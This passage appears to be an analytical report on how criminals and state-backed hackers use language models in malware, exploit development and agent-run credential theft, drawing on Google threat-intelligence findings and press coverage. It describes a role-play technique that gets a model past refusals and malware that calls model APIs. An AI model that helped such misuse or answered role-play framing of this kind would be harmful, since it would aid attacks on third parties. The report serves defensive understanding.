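PROMPTSTEAL therefore has the strongest evidence of real harm among the programs that request code or actions from a model. GTIG did not say how many computers the malware reached or what APT28 took from them.

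A broader count suggests that this pattern is typical. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026) examined 405 samples for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Only 12 had appeared on customers' computers running the company's protection software. The rest, about 97%, existed only on VirusTotal and in sandboxes, the isolated systems where analysts run suspicious files. Most of the samples were proofs of concept, security tests or researchers' submissions.

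Unit 42 sees only its own customers, who are better protected than most people, so it could easily miss a program aimed at Ukrainian offices or Argentine phone users. The sample also includes malware that merely imitates an AI brand and code that a model wrote beforehand, so not all 12 query a model. Still, the count shows that treating every collected sample as an attack can be badly misleading.

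NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* explains that researchers at New York University's engineering school developed PROMPTLOCK, the experimental ransomware on Google's November 2025 list, and that ESET at first mistook it for an active threat. The mistake is easy to make because a file on VirusTotal looks much the same whether a criminal or a researcher wrote it.

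### Depending on someone else's model

Malware that queries a language model needs permission to use it. PROMPTFLUX has an API key written into its code. Once Google disables that key, every copy that contains it loses access at the same time. The variant that rewrites itself every hour has the same weakness, because it copies the key into each new version.

The provider can also train the model to refuse such requests, as Google said it did after finding PROMPTFLUX, or retire the model. PROMPTFLUX's author anticipated the model's retirement by requesting the latest version of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ordinary malware doesn't have these problems, since its instructions come from its own code or from a server that the attackers control.

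PROMPTSPY starts with a built-in API key. If Google disables that key, the operators can send the program another from their command server without reinstalling anything. The replacement might come from the market in stolen API keys. The operators can also switch the program to a different server for remote control. GTIG took this as a sign that the developers had expected defenders to block parts of their system.

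Replaceable keys help only while the phone can reach the attackers' command server, so defenders could prevent a replacement by taking the server down before it sends out a new address or key. PROMPTSPY also sends Gemini the same general instructions each time, so Google could try to recognize those even if the key changes. If ESET is right that the choice of model is fixed, the loop would stop working once Google withdrew Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the small model it uses. The remote control would keep working in any of these cases because it doesn't depend on Gemini.

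Another solution is to use several providers. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that researchers at Cisco's security group Talos found. It lets language models choose its next action in place of a human operator. According to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026), it queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini, and can carry on if one of them is unavailable. A single company therefore could not stop it by closing an account.

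CLOSEDQUORUM is closer to a full agent than PROMPTSPY, but the evidence that anyone has used it is weaker still. Neely (2026), in *When command and control moves into model APIs*, notes that the public sample contains only dummy credentials and that Talos had not confirmed any use against real targets. Neely also notes that requests to a provider may leave traces on its systems. The program is harder to shut down because it uses four providers, but each of them has a chance to notice it.

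QUIETVAULT, the credential stealer from Google's 2025 list, uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer, so the attacker doesn't need their own account. This works only on machines that have such tools, but QUIETVAULT looks for software developers' credentials, and developers are among the people most likely to have these tools.

### CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM: filler that AI wrote beforehand

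Attackers can avoid all these difficulties by using AI before an attack and leaving it out of the finished malware. GTIG found this approach in CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two programs that hackers with suspected links to Russia used against Ukrainian organizations. Both contain large amounts of harmless code meant to make the harmful part harder to spot.

LONGSTREAM, which downloads further malware, contains filler code that checks 32 times whether the computer's clock is set to daylight saving time, when an ordinary program might reasonably check once. CANFAIL's filler is easier to identify because comments in the code mark certain blocks as unused. GTIG concluded that the attacker had probably asked a model for a lot of inactive code, and the model had added the comments.

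The hackers may also have used AI to deliver CANFAIL. Security Affairs' *Suspected Russian hackers deploy CANFAIL malware against Ukraine* quotes GTIG's finding that the phishing emails appeared to be written by a language model and followed a formal, official template. The emails linked to a Google Drive archive containing the malware, which often had a name that made it look like a PDF. When the victim opened the file, it displayed a false error message and downloaded the next stage in the background.

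In May GTIG listed CANFAIL, LONGSTREAM, PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE as malware with AI-enabled ways of hiding. A provider could cut off PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE by disabling an API key, but closing the account that produced CANFAIL's filler would not affect the copies already in Ukraine.

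## May 2026: a zero-day exploit built with AI

The hackers who sent CANFAIL to Ukraine used AI to write padding for their malware. In the main case of the May 11 issue, GTIG believes criminals used AI to help make a zero-day exploit, the first such case it had found.

### The planned attack

According to Google, several prominent criminal hackers were planning mass exploitation together, using the same flaw against as many systems as possible. While analyzing exploits connected with the plan, GTIG found a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser. GTIG told the tool's maker, which fixed the flaw. *‘It’s here’: Google issues dire warning after catching hackers using AI* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Google also informed law enforcement and had no evidence linking the hackers to a hostile government.

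Google did not name the tool or the hackers, and it did not disclose how it found the script. Hultquist said in CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it* that the group had a "strong record of high-profile incidents and mass exploitation". Only traeai's *Google Says Criminal Hackers Used A.I. to Find a Major Software Flaw*, a repost of a New York Times article, indicates when GTIG detected the flaw, placing it in the few months before the report.

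Two-factor authentication asks users for a second proof of identity after their password, such as a code from their phone. The exploit skipped only this second step, so an attacker still needed a valid username and password. GTIG doesn't say where the criminals would have found them, but criminals trade stolen passwords in large numbers. Two-factor authentication exists to make such passwords useless on their own, and the exploit would have removed that protection from a tool people use to manage other computers. The threat was still narrower than a flaw that lets anyone in, because the hackers could have reached only those systems for which they had a password.

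The criminals would probably have moved fast. Hultquist told Help Net Security (*Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI*, 2026) that criminals can't easily keep using a zero-day for long, because they have to make themselves known to their victims to extort them. Once victims start investigating, the software's maker soon learns of the flaw, so an extortionist does better to hit many targets at once.

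It is less certain that Google stopped the attack. In its report's summary, GTIG first wrote of a criminal "using" the exploit, then wrote that the criminal had planned to use it and that GTIG's discovery "may have prevented its use". Press accounts were firmer. Quartz (2026), for example, reported that the developer fixed the flaw before the hackers could carry out their plan. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) gave another possible reason for the lack of victims, saying that errors in the hackers' implementation probably got in the way. The attack might have failed at first even without Google, although competent hackers would presumably have corrected the errors and tried again.

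### A trust assumption in the login code

The flaw was in the administration tool, and the Python script was the exploit. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) placed the flaw in the script, an easy mistake to make because Google had described a vulnerability "implemented in a Python script". The difference matters because AI could have helped write the script without helping find the flaw.

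GTIG described the flaw as a mistake in the program's logic. The developer had hardcoded a trust assumption, meaning that the code always treated something as trustworthy without checking it. This contradicted the tool's rule about two-factor authentication. Many famous software flaws are instead mistakes in handling data, such as writing data outside the memory reserved for it or passing a user's input to a database without checking it first.

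Google hasn't published the details, but an office building can illustrate the idea. People have to show a badge at the front desk, but the guard has been told to wave through anyone arriving from the parking garage, because whoever wrote the instructions assumed the garage had its own badge check. It doesn't, so anyone who knows about the exception can walk in through the garage. The guard is following instructions, so no alarm goes off.

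This is why common testing tools miss such flaws. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of strange inputs and watches for crashes, but login code with a misplaced exception lets the user in without crashing. Static analysis examines code without running it, often by tracing whether outside data can reach a dangerous operation such as a database command. Here the outcome was an ordinary login, and a tool can't flag it as a mistake unless someone has specified which logins should fail.

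A language model can compare what the code does with what its developer seems to have wanted. Comments and function names may indicate that every user must pass the second check, while a few lines elsewhere make an exception. A model trained on a lot of code and writing about code may find the contradiction. Human auditors work the same way, but they are slow and expensive, and few have time to read all of a free program's code. Anyone can download an open-source tool's code and give it to a model, so the hackers wouldn't have had to steal it. Google added that the best models still struggle with the complicated permission rules in large companies' software.

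### How GTIG recognized AI in the script

GTIG does not believe that the criminals used Gemini. O'Brien reported that the model was most likely not Claude Mythos either. Anthropic had announced Mythos, which has strong hacking abilities, a month earlier and released it only to selected organizations. Google didn't say which model it was. The published case that the criminals used AI therefore includes no prompts and is based on the "structure and content" of the exploits.

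The script contained many docstrings, which are passages in Python code that explain what a piece of the program does. They read like a tutorial. Programmers write docstrings for colleagues and users, so a criminal with a secret exploit would have little reason to include them.

It also contained an invented severity score. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10, and a score is normally published once a flaw is public. This flaw wasn't public, so there was no published score to copy. A person could have worked one out with a free online calculator, but it wouldn't have helped in an attack. A language model has learned from many published descriptions of flaws that include a score, so it might well add one because the format seems to require it.

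GTIG's remaining clues were stylistic, including detailed help menus, neat code for coloring text on the screen, and a general resemblance to textbook Python. These would prove little on their own, because security researchers often publish exploits with help menus and colored text, and a criminal could have started from one of those. All the clues together, especially the score, are harder to explain if no AI model was involved.

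GTIG had also relied on style as evidence of AI use in COINBAIT and CANFAIL, but COINBAIT's use of Lovable's servers was stronger evidence. Google has published nothing similar for the zero-day script. Hultquist told The New York Times that Google had other indicators that AI wrote the code, but declined to discuss them.

Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency who saw the findings before publication, called the clues "the closest thing yet to a fingerprint at the crime scene", Quartz reported. He also warned that it can be difficult to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a piece of code, according to the article that traeai reposted.

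The most direct objection came from Martin Cid Magazine, which is not a specialist security publication. It pointed out that Google was asking readers to accept its internal analysis, and that none of the outside confirmations included an independent forensic examination of the exploit. The objection is fair. Rob Joyce's opinion carries weight, but he reviewed Google's findings rather than testing them, and GTIG didn't say how often analysts get this sort of judgment wrong. Other researchers can't do much better while the script and the tool stay secret. This is a reason to want more evidence, but the magazine offered no other explanation for the invented score.

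Even if GTIG is right, the script's style can't show how much of the work the model did. The same docstrings could appear whether the model wrote the whole script from a short description or a hacker wrote a rough version and asked a chatbot to tidy it up and add explanations.

The method will also catch fewer attackers as they become more careful. Unmitigated Risk's *The First AI-Built Zero-Day Is Not the Interesting Part*, a post by a security practitioner who accepts GTIG's conclusion, warns that defenders who look for the usual marks of AI writing will increasingly miss it. A hacker can remove the docstrings in a minute, or ask the model to do it. Hultquist told Axios that for every zero-day Google can trace back to AI, "there are probably many more out there". That is plausible because the marks are so easy to remove, but GTIG could not use this method to count scripts without them.

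### Whether AI also found the flaw

GTIG claimed that the criminals used a model for more than writing the script. It stated high confidence that they had used one to support both "the discovery and weaponization" of the flaw, and it headed the case with the claim that criminals had discovered a zero-day using AI. Almost all the published clues concern the weaponization. If a skilled hacker had noticed the flaw while reading the tool's code, or bought it from someone who had, and then asked a chatbot for a script, that script could have had the same tutorial, invented score and tidy layout.

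GTIG's other argument was that language models are good at finding flaws of this kind. CyberScoop notes that Big Sleep, Google's own AI agent for finding flaws, discovered a zero-day in late 2024, and Anthropic said when it announced Mythos that the model had found thousands. So it is quite possible that a model found this one. But people were finding logic flaws long before language models existed, and a criminal group with a record of mass exploitation presumably includes people who can read code. The type of flaw makes AI discovery somewhat more likely but is far from proving it.

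Accounts also differ on what Google knew. CyberScoop reported that GTIG was fairly confident that the group had used AI in a meaningful way throughout, but had yet to determine whether AI had discovered the flaw. O'Brien reported that Google had found evidence that the hackers used a model to discover it. Axios gave both versions in one article, first reporting that the criminals identified the bug and used AI to help exploit it, and later that the model "appeared to identify" the trust assumption. In the summary *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, Larsen (2026), a member of the GTIG team, claimed only that the exploit was "developed with the assistance of AI".

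Some of this may depend on what "support" means. If a hacker already suspected the login code and asked a model to check it, the model supported the discovery, but that is a much smaller achievement than finding the flaw in a large program with no hint of where to look.

Google may have been unsure how strongly to claim that the criminals used an AI model. The New York Times and Pan (2026), in *Google*, both quoted the key sentence with the words "likely leveraged", but the sentence on Google's website has no "likely", so Google seems to have changed it at some point. In intelligence writing, confidence usually describes the quality of the evidence and "likely" describes the odds. The quoted version therefore claims good evidence that the criminals probably used a model, while the website's version sounds close to certain. Google added no published evidence about the discovery to justify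 the difference.

Unmitigated Risk goes further than GTIG by treating what GTIG wrote about models in general as a description of what one model did in this case. It says the model did the difficult part, which used to require a competent human auditor, and the criminals made the mistake of shipping a script that still looked like a tutorial.

The published evidence, which doesn't include the prompts, shows that a model very probably wrote at least part of the script, but not whether a model found the flaw. The prompts would probably settle that by showing whether someone gave a model the tool's code and asked for flaws, or described a flaw and asked for a script.

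In February, Hultquist expected small criminal groups to gain more from AI than state-backed ones. The group in this case was well known and experienced, so the case doesn't show that AI lets beginners create zero-day exploits. The public can't tell whether AI gave the group an ability it lacked or saved it a few days' work.

### APT45, UNC2814 and the WooYun cases

With the state-backed groups, by contrast, GTIG could see some of what the hackers asked, but it reported no finished exploit.

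APT45 is a North Korean group also known as Andariel and Onyx Sleet, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Day 2FA Bypass for Mass Exploitation* (2026). The group used thousands of repetitive prompts to work through CVEs (entries in a public catalog of known flaws) and check proof-of-concept exploits (programs that demonstrate a flaw). These were not zero-days, but known flaws are still useful to attackers because many organizations take weeks or months to install a fix. A group with a large stock of tested exploits is also more likely to have one that fits a given target. GTIG concluded that APT45 was building a stock that would be impractical to manage without AI.

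Google counted prompts, many of which may have been about the same flaw, but Axios reported the figure as thousands of exploits. GTIG didn't say how many exploits worked or whether APT45 attacked anyone with them.

Unmitigated Risk has a good explanation for why a group would work this way. Language models are unreliable, and asking them the same kind of question thousands of times is a cheap way around that. If only one answer in fifty were useful, 5,000 prompts would still produce a hundred useful answers for people to pick out. Checking the answers is the weak point, because a model's opinion that an exploit works may also be wrong. The dependable test is to run the exploit on a practice system. GTIG wrote that the prompts "validate" exploits but did not explain how.

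UNC2814, a suspected Chinese espionage group, wanted Gemini's help finding flaws in TP-Link router software and in programs that use the Odette File Transfer Protocol, which is common in the car industry for exchanging business files. It told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor or as an expert in C and C++, programming languages often used for such devices. In the example GTIG published, the user claimed to be auditing a device for flaws that would let someone run code on it without logging in. Such a flaw would be more dangerous than the one the criminals' exploit targeted, because an attacker wouldn't need a password.

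The invented role is meant to keep the model from refusing. GTIG introduced such role-playing among "sophisticated" approaches but, in the caption to its example, more accurately called it a simple technique. GTIG didn't report that Gemini found any flaw for UNC2814, or say how much Gemini helped the group.

The dataset of old flaws comes from WooYun, a Chinese platform where security researchers reported a great many flaws between 2010 and 2016. Someone has since distilled these reports into an add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. GTIG saw hackers experimenting with the add-on but didn't name them.

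The add-on gives the model lessons from past cases along with the code under examination, so the model can look for similar mistakes. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't involve retraining the model. GTIG thought the examples could direct a model to logic flaws it might otherwise miss.

Reports from 2010 may still be useful. The project's own page, tanweai's *WooYun Legacy*, argues that mistakes in business logic outlast the technology around them. Its example is an online shop that accepts the price sent by the customer's browser without checking it, a mistake developers could make as easily in 2026 as in 2012. The criminals' zero-day was also a logic flaw, although GTIG did not connect that group with the add-on.

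Sources give different sizes for the collection. Google gave more than 85,000 cases and The Hacker News more than 5,000, while tanweai's page now advertises 22,132 cases of business-logic flaws. Trail of Bits' *wooyun-legacy* (2026), a version that the security company distributes for authorized testing, gives 88,636. The total is weak evidence of how well the add-on works, and GTIG published no test of whether a model finds more flaws with it. The Trail of Bits version shows that defenders want the same help, so having the add-on is not a sign of bad intentions.

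### What was new since February

| May case | Flaws involved | Result that GTIG reported | Closest case in February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals' exploit | One previously unknown flaw | A script, but no confirmed victims | None |
| APT45 | Publicly known flaws | A larger stock of exploits, but no particular attack | APT31's automated analysis of flaws |
| UNC2814 | Flaws it hoped to find in routers and file-transfer software | None | APT31's cybersecurity expert role |
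| WooYun add-on | Mainly logic flaws in code | None | UNC795's code-auditing tool |

The criminals' script was the main new development. In February, Google listed research on publicly known flaws as one of the ordinary ways state-backed groups used Gemini. Three months later, GTIG had an exploit for an unpublished flaw and good evidence that a model had helped write it. The script is also firmer evidence of a result than a chat log, because GTIG could examine it directly. It came from criminals, whereas the February report had concentrated on governments.

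Most of the state-backed activity continued what state-backed groups were already doing. UNC2814 used APT31's role-playing trick with different targets. APT45 took research into known flaws further by repeating it thousands of times, which changed the scale more than the method. The WooYun add-on was a more thoughtful attempt to improve a model's auditing than anything GTIG had described in February, but UNC795 had already been working on an AI tool to audit code.

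Google described the period since February as a shift to the "industrial-scale application" of AI. The flaw research doesn't fully support that description. It involved thousands of prompts, which a simple script can send in an afternoon, and the people trying to copy Gemini had sent more than 100,000. Ryan Dewhurst, head of threat intelligence at the security company watchTowr, described a more gradual change. He told The Hacker News that AI is making it faster to find and exploit flaws, but that the time defenders have to react had already been shrinking for years.

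There is also no sign of an AI agent in the zero-day case. GTIG did not report that the finished script contacts a model, as PROMPTSPY does, or chooses its own targets. The criminals may have written it with a coding agent or copied it from a chat window. As far as anyone outside Google knows, people would have supplied the passwords, picked the victims and started the attack. In the same report, GTIG described a suspected China-linked hacker who gave agents more of that work when targeting a Japanese technology company.

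## From trials of agent tools to a six-hour credential theft

The hacker in the May issue used two agentic tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against the Japanese company and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. In February, GTIG had reported only that APT31 mentioned Hexstrike to Gemini, possibly as part of a cover story. In September, it described a theft in which agents did much of the work after the break-in.

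### Hexstrike and Strix in East Asia

The attacker combined Hexstrike with Graphiti, a memory system that stores facts as a network of linked items and records when each was true. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and scanning a large company produces a lot of it, so an agent without a memory may scan the same machine twice or overlook one it found an hour earlier. Graphiti gave this agent a lasting record of the targets' attack surface, the parts of their systems that outsiders can reach.

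According to Google, the agent used this record to switch between reconnaissance programs "based on its internal reasoning". Google named two of the programs, one that lists a company's web addresses and one that checks which of them respond. A script could run them in a fixed order, but an agent can change its next step based on the results, for example if they include an old test server. Google gave no example of a choice the agent made, so it is hard to tell how much the agent did that a script couldn't have done.

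Strix uses several agents to look for flaws and then check whether they are real. People usually spend a lot of time on this checking because automatic scanners raise many false alarms. Checking is also closer to a break-in than reconnaissance is, since the surest way to confirm a flaw is to try exploiting it.

GTIG reported no break-in at either organization and didn't say whether Strix found any flaws or how long the activity lasted. It cautiously concluded that the combination of tools "suggests a transition" towards frameworks that can search for weaknesses on a large scale with little human oversight. Google introduced the case more boldly, calling the model "an active participant in the offensive chain" that can make tactical decisions "at machine speed". But it only described decisions about which scanning program to run next. As far as the account shows, a person had picked both the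 targets and the tools.

GTIG said other hackers were still trying out OpenClaw and OneClaw, two more agentic tools, alongside deliberately vulnerable test systems. It thought they wanted to make their exploits more reliable before using them. GTIG mentioned this directly after describing APT45's thousands of prompts, and it may explain how a group could check so many exploits, although GTIG didn't say that APT45 used these tools.

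### How the six-hour theft worked

The main case in the September issue dates from the second quarter, so it happened no more than about seven weeks after the May issue came out, and possibly before.

An attacker who GTIG suspected was financially motivated broke into an organization's cloud systems. The attacker then gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of written instructions, and used it to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of third parties' credentials in under six hours. The breached organization served mainly as a base for the campaign. Other companies that noticed the scans would have traced them to a legitimate business.

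A coding chatbot suits this work because it can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, which is what programmers use it for. The attacker's instructions were in Markdown, a simple format for text documents, and served as a manual for the agents. None of the press accounts names the chatbot or explains whether it objected. If a company hosted the chatbot, that company may have a record of the requests.

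| Step | Who carried it out |
|---|---|
| Breaking into the organization's cloud | The attacker, by most accounts |
| Supplying the prompt and the instructions | The attacker |
| Planning and building the campaign | The attacker with the coding chatbot |
| Managing the scans for flaws | Agents |
| Fixing errors during the scans | Agents |
| Changing network addresses | Agents |
| Collecting the credentials | Agents, following the instructions |
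| Using or selling the credentials | Unknown |

Accounts of the break-in differ slightly. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* first credits AI agents with compromising the cloud system, but later describes the attacker compromising it to deploy the agents. Riley put the break-in before the agents, as did Morris in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. That order makes more sense because the agents ran inside the cloud system they would have had to break into. Nobody has published how the attacker got in, so AI may have helped with that step in some other way.

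Much of what the agents did is ordinary automation. Criminals have long used scripts to scan the internet for flaws, and have long switched between network addresses because a website may block one that sends too many suspicious requests. Of the tasks in the table, the attacker most needed a model for fixing errors. When a server replies in a format that a script's author didn't expect, the script usually stops or skips that server, and somebody has to notice and repair the code. An agent can read the error, change the code and carry on.

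The accounts are less clear about how closely the attacker watched the agents, and none reports how often the attacker stepped in. ITPro wrote that the agents handled the scans, the errors and the address changes "without manual intervention". Riley similarly reported that troubleshooting and address changes ran without an operator. CyberInsider wrote only that the agents didn't need continuous human input, and Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, described "little manual input". All four descriptions fit an attacker who left the agents unattended, but the last two also fit one who watched and occasionally corrected them.

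### What the six hours include

SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* quotes GTIG's six-hour figure as the time the attacker took to "plan, build, and execute" the campaign. That doesn't appear to include the break-in. It probably doesn't include writing the instructions either, since both ITPro and Riley call them preconfigured. The attacker could have spent anywhere from an afternoon to several weeks on them.

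This makes the figure less impressive as a measure of the total work, but the attack is no less worrying, because the attacker has to write the instructions only once. With access to another organization's cloud, the attacker, or anyone else who obtained the files, could use them to start a second campaign almost immediately.

CyberInsider reported that GTIG's researchers were struck by how quickly and independently the agents combined hacking techniques, but saw nothing new in the techniques themselves. The published details support the latter point, since no account mentions a zero-day or any unusual method of stealing credentials.

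The evidence that the agents worked independently is also fairly good, because Mandiant could examine the instructions as well as the results. The evidence that they made the attack faster is weaker. GTIG published no estimate of how long the same campaign would have taken without agents, and an experienced criminal with finished scripts might also have collected thousands of credentials in an afternoon. The agents probably saved the most time if the attacker had no finished scripts, because they wrote the code and fixed it as problems came up.

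eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026) suggests another way to think about the speed. AI may matter less for the number of tasks it can do than for shortening the wait between one successful step and the next. People sleep, get distracted and take time to read their results, whereas an agent can start the next step within seconds. An attack that begins when a security team goes home could be over before the team returns.

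Hultquist made a similar point to ITPro, predicting that criminals will move towards "attacks that are faster than we can respond to". Hultquist also called the case a "mass exploitation campaign", whereas GTIG's report calls it credential harvesting. The difference may only be wording, or the agents may have exploited flaws in other organizations' systems to reach the credentials, rather than just gathering keys that developers had carelessly left in public. The scans for flaws suggest the second explanation, but the accounts don't specify which flaws the agents looked for or which systems they entered.

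The thousands of stolen credentials may have come from far fewer victims, since a single badly protected server may hold dozens of passwords and keys. Some of the credentials may also have expired. EconoTimes' *Google Details AI-Driven Theft of Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) pointed out that Google gave no exact count and did not explain what became of the credentials. The campaign did little damage if the attacker never used them, but if they were sold, they may have led to break-ins months later that nobody connected with this theft.

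ITPro reported that the framework let the attacker work at a scale and speed more typical of larger groups with more resources. SecurityWeek's headline called this "nation-state-level reach", which goes too far. State-backed groups also stand out for choosing particular targets and staying hidden for years, and a noisy sweep for other people's passwords requires neither. The case fits Hultquist's earlier expectation about small criminal groups but doesn't confirm it, because GTIG hasn't published how many people were behind the theft or how skilled they were.

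CyberInsider advises defenders to limit what cloud credentials can do, replace any that have leaked, and watch for unusual use of computing power and paid online services. These measures are familiar, but it also advises treating the files that configure AI agents as sensitive. This is sensible because such files are plain text and can look like a developer's notes, so a malware scanner is unlikely to flag one that describes, in English, how to scan for flaws.

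### The question of who did it

SecurityWeek attributed the six-hour theft to TeamPCP, a criminal group that GTIG calls UNC6780 and that steals credentials with a program named DUSTMAKER. The Hacker News, however, attributed the theft to a financially motivated group and introduced TeamPCP separately, in connection with poisoned open-source software. EconoTimes reported that Google had not identified the attacker.

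SecurityWeek is probably mistaken. GTIG named UNC6780 repeatedly in the same issue, so it had no obvious reason to omit the name here if it thought the group was responsible. Both cases involve criminals who steal credentials, and someone summarizing a long report could easily confuse them. TeamPCP could still be responsible for the theft, but the published evidence doesn't show it.

### The Recon server

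GTIG also found a command-and-control server that its operators had left exposed to the internet. According to CyberInsider, the server ran an agentic reconnaissance platform named Recon. It held files of instructions and background knowledge for agents, a document on using agents to research flaws, and a folder for memory. Another folder was named after OpenClaw, one of the tools GTIG had seen hackers trying out in May.

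The platform later appeared as a production dashboard, a control page for a system in regular use. The dashboard could organize more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services, and validate them by testing whether they still worked. Validation is tedious but adds a lot of value, because a buyer will pay more for working keys than for a list that may be years old.

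The 23,800 figure does not appear to be the exact number behind the "thousands" of credentials stolen in the six-hour theft. CyberInsider reported that GTIG discovered the server separately, and no account connects the two operations. Mandiant reconstructed the theft by investigating a break-in, while the evidence for Recon comes from the attackers' own server. EconoTimes noted that Google didn't give a precise figure for the theft, though it would have had one if GTIG had thought the two operations were the same.

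Pan may have mixed up details from two cases. Pan writes that the instructions in the six-hour theft were in files named AGENTS.md and KNOWLEDGE.md, but CyberInsider lists those names among the contents of the Recon server. Both reports could be correct, since AGENTS.md is a common name for instructions to coding agents. However, CyberInsider gives the two names as part of a longer list from the server, which makes it more likely that Pan attributed them to the wrong case.

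Mitchell quotes GTIG on an operation that marked a change from "passive, endpoint-focused infostealers to offensive agentic harvesting". Infostealers are programs that collect passwords from the computers they infect. Mitchell doesn't identify the operation, and the description would fit either Recon or the six-hour theft, so readers can't tell from the quotation which one GTIG considered more important.

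Recon seems to have been a lasting business, while the six-hour theft may have been a single campaign. The number of secrets is also more precise. But CyberInsider's account does not make clear how the secrets got there. Agents may have stolen all of them, or the operators may have bought some from other criminals and used the platform to sort them. It is also unclear how many of the 23,800 passed the test.

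GTIG could look inside Recon because its operators made a basic mistake in protecting it. Operators who secured their server properly would have left GTIG much less to find, so the discovery shows that such platforms exist but is a poor guide to how many there are.

### Attack systems that hackers tried to build

The attacker in the May issue used tools other people had made. In September, GTIG described a China-linked espionage group that turned to Gemini for help designing its own system. The system was supposed to observe a target, reason about what to do, and carry out the early work of a break-in by itself. That work included port scanning, which finds the points where a computer accepts connections, and identifying the software behind each one.

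The group got no further than trying to build it, and Riley reported that Google disabled the assets tied to the effort. The two facts may be connected, but none of the accounts specifies whether the design was failing before Google stepped in. The group could also have continued with another company's model or one it ran on its own machines. So it is safer to conclude that GTIG saw no working system than that the group never had one.

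The design was also modest given the effort it would have taken to build. Hexstrike, which anyone can download, already lets a model run scanning programs. A group might still want its own version, perhaps because defenders have learned to recognize traces of well-known tools, but GTIG's reported findings don't include a reason.

Mitchell describes a second China-linked group with a more ambitious plan. It was using AI development tools to build an automated pipeline for exploiting flaws and doing the work that follows a break-in. The group asked several models for exploit scripts, phishing messages and help with errors. This was still mostly prompting, though the goal was to build something more automated. SecurityWeek also described the group as experimenting, and neither outlet reported that the pipeline had been used against a victim.

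Most of the state-backed activity in the September issue resembled February's. According to SecurityWeek, APT42 was still using Gemini and other models to find email addresses, research people and translate text. A China-linked group that GTIG calls Basin Castle asked models to profile valuable targets, translate phishing messages and help with commands after a break-in. UNC1069, a North Korean group, was increasingly using AI to steal cryptocurrency.

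Some uses fell between prompting and agents. Mitchell reported that UNC5792, a group based in Russia, had experimented with AI models in bots that monitor Telegram channels for information of interest to the Russian authorities. Such a bot can send each new message to a model and save the answer without making any larger decisions.

The word "autonomous" also appeared in descriptions of ordinary prompting. Gizmodo wrote that hackers traced to Iran had Gemini autonomously define camera angles, lighting and skin texture for realistic fake images. Mitchell's account of Iranian activity says more simply that operators used AI to write prompts for image generators. Asking a chatbot to fill in the details of a picture saves effort.

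### GTIG's statement on full autonomy

*From Prompting to Autonomy*, the September issue, describes "highly autonomous systems" that can make decisions "without the need for human oversight", according to a passage quoted by Gizmodo. But GTIG also said it had not seen full autonomy in real attacks. The press reported this statement in two versions with different meanings.

According to Riley, GTIG had not observed fully autonomous attack pipelines used against targets in the wild. eSecurity Planet likewise wrote that Google had not observed a fully autonomous attack from beginning to end. CyberInsider reported a much narrower claim, that GTIG had not seen hackers use a pipeline that both discovers zero-days and exploits them against real targets without human help.

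CyberInsider's version is probably closer to what GTIG wrote, because a reporter shortening a technical sentence may well drop the words about zero-days but is unlikely to add them.

On the narrow reading, the statement rules out only attacks in which a system finds a zero-day, writes a working exploit and uses it on a victim. That is consistent with the six-hour theft, because no account of the theft mentions a zero-day. Agents could have chosen the target, broken in, stolen the credentials and sold them, and the statement would still have been true as long as they used flaws that were already public.

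The theft is compatible with the broad reading because a person was involved at the start and probably at the end. By most accounts, the attacker broke into the cloud without the agents, then gave them a goal and instructions. Somebody presumably also planned to use the credentials. In between, the agents worked for a long time with little or no help, which is enough to call them highly autonomous but not to call the whole attack fully autonomous.

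eSecurity Planet's phrase for this is that agents coordinate parts of an attack "under human direction". The attacker in the six-hour case certainly directed the agents, but may have left them to work without oversight.

For the organizations that lost credentials, it made little difference that a person had carried out the first break-in, because they still faced scans that adapted to errors and kept changing addresses. Full autonomy would matter more for the number of attacks. While each campaign needs someone to break into a cloud and set up the agents, the number of people with the skill and time to do this limits the number of campaigns. A system that also handled the first break-in would loosen that limit.

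Like GTIG's February statement about AutoGPT, this one covers only what GTIG had observed. A victim's logs may not show whether a person or an agent issued a command, so GTIG could have seen a fully autonomous attack without recognizing it.

How much changed in the following ten weeks also depends on which reading is right. If GTIG's September statement covered every kind of automated attack, the framework that Markovic described in November, which exploited already patched flaws without human input, would be a first for GTIG. If the statement covered only zero-days, it would still have been true in November.

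## How attackers get AI accounts, keys and computing power

The agents in the six-hour theft needed access to a model throughout the campaign. A hacker who prompts a chatbot can manage with one account and a few dozen questions a day. An agent queries its model after every step, and each query usually includes the goal, the instructions and the results so far. If each step adds 1,000 words to the query, the model has processed a total of almost 1.3 million words by the fiftieth step. Providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, but a long task still costs far more than a conversation.

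Attackers also lose access more often than ordinary customers do, because providers close the accounts they catch. Google does this, and so does Anthropic, whose *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers hacking, fraud and other operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Losing an account can stop an agent halfway through an attack, while for someone typing questions it is only a nuisance. Attackers who want to run agents regularly therefore need a lot of access and a way to replace it.

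### Xanthorox and the market for API keys

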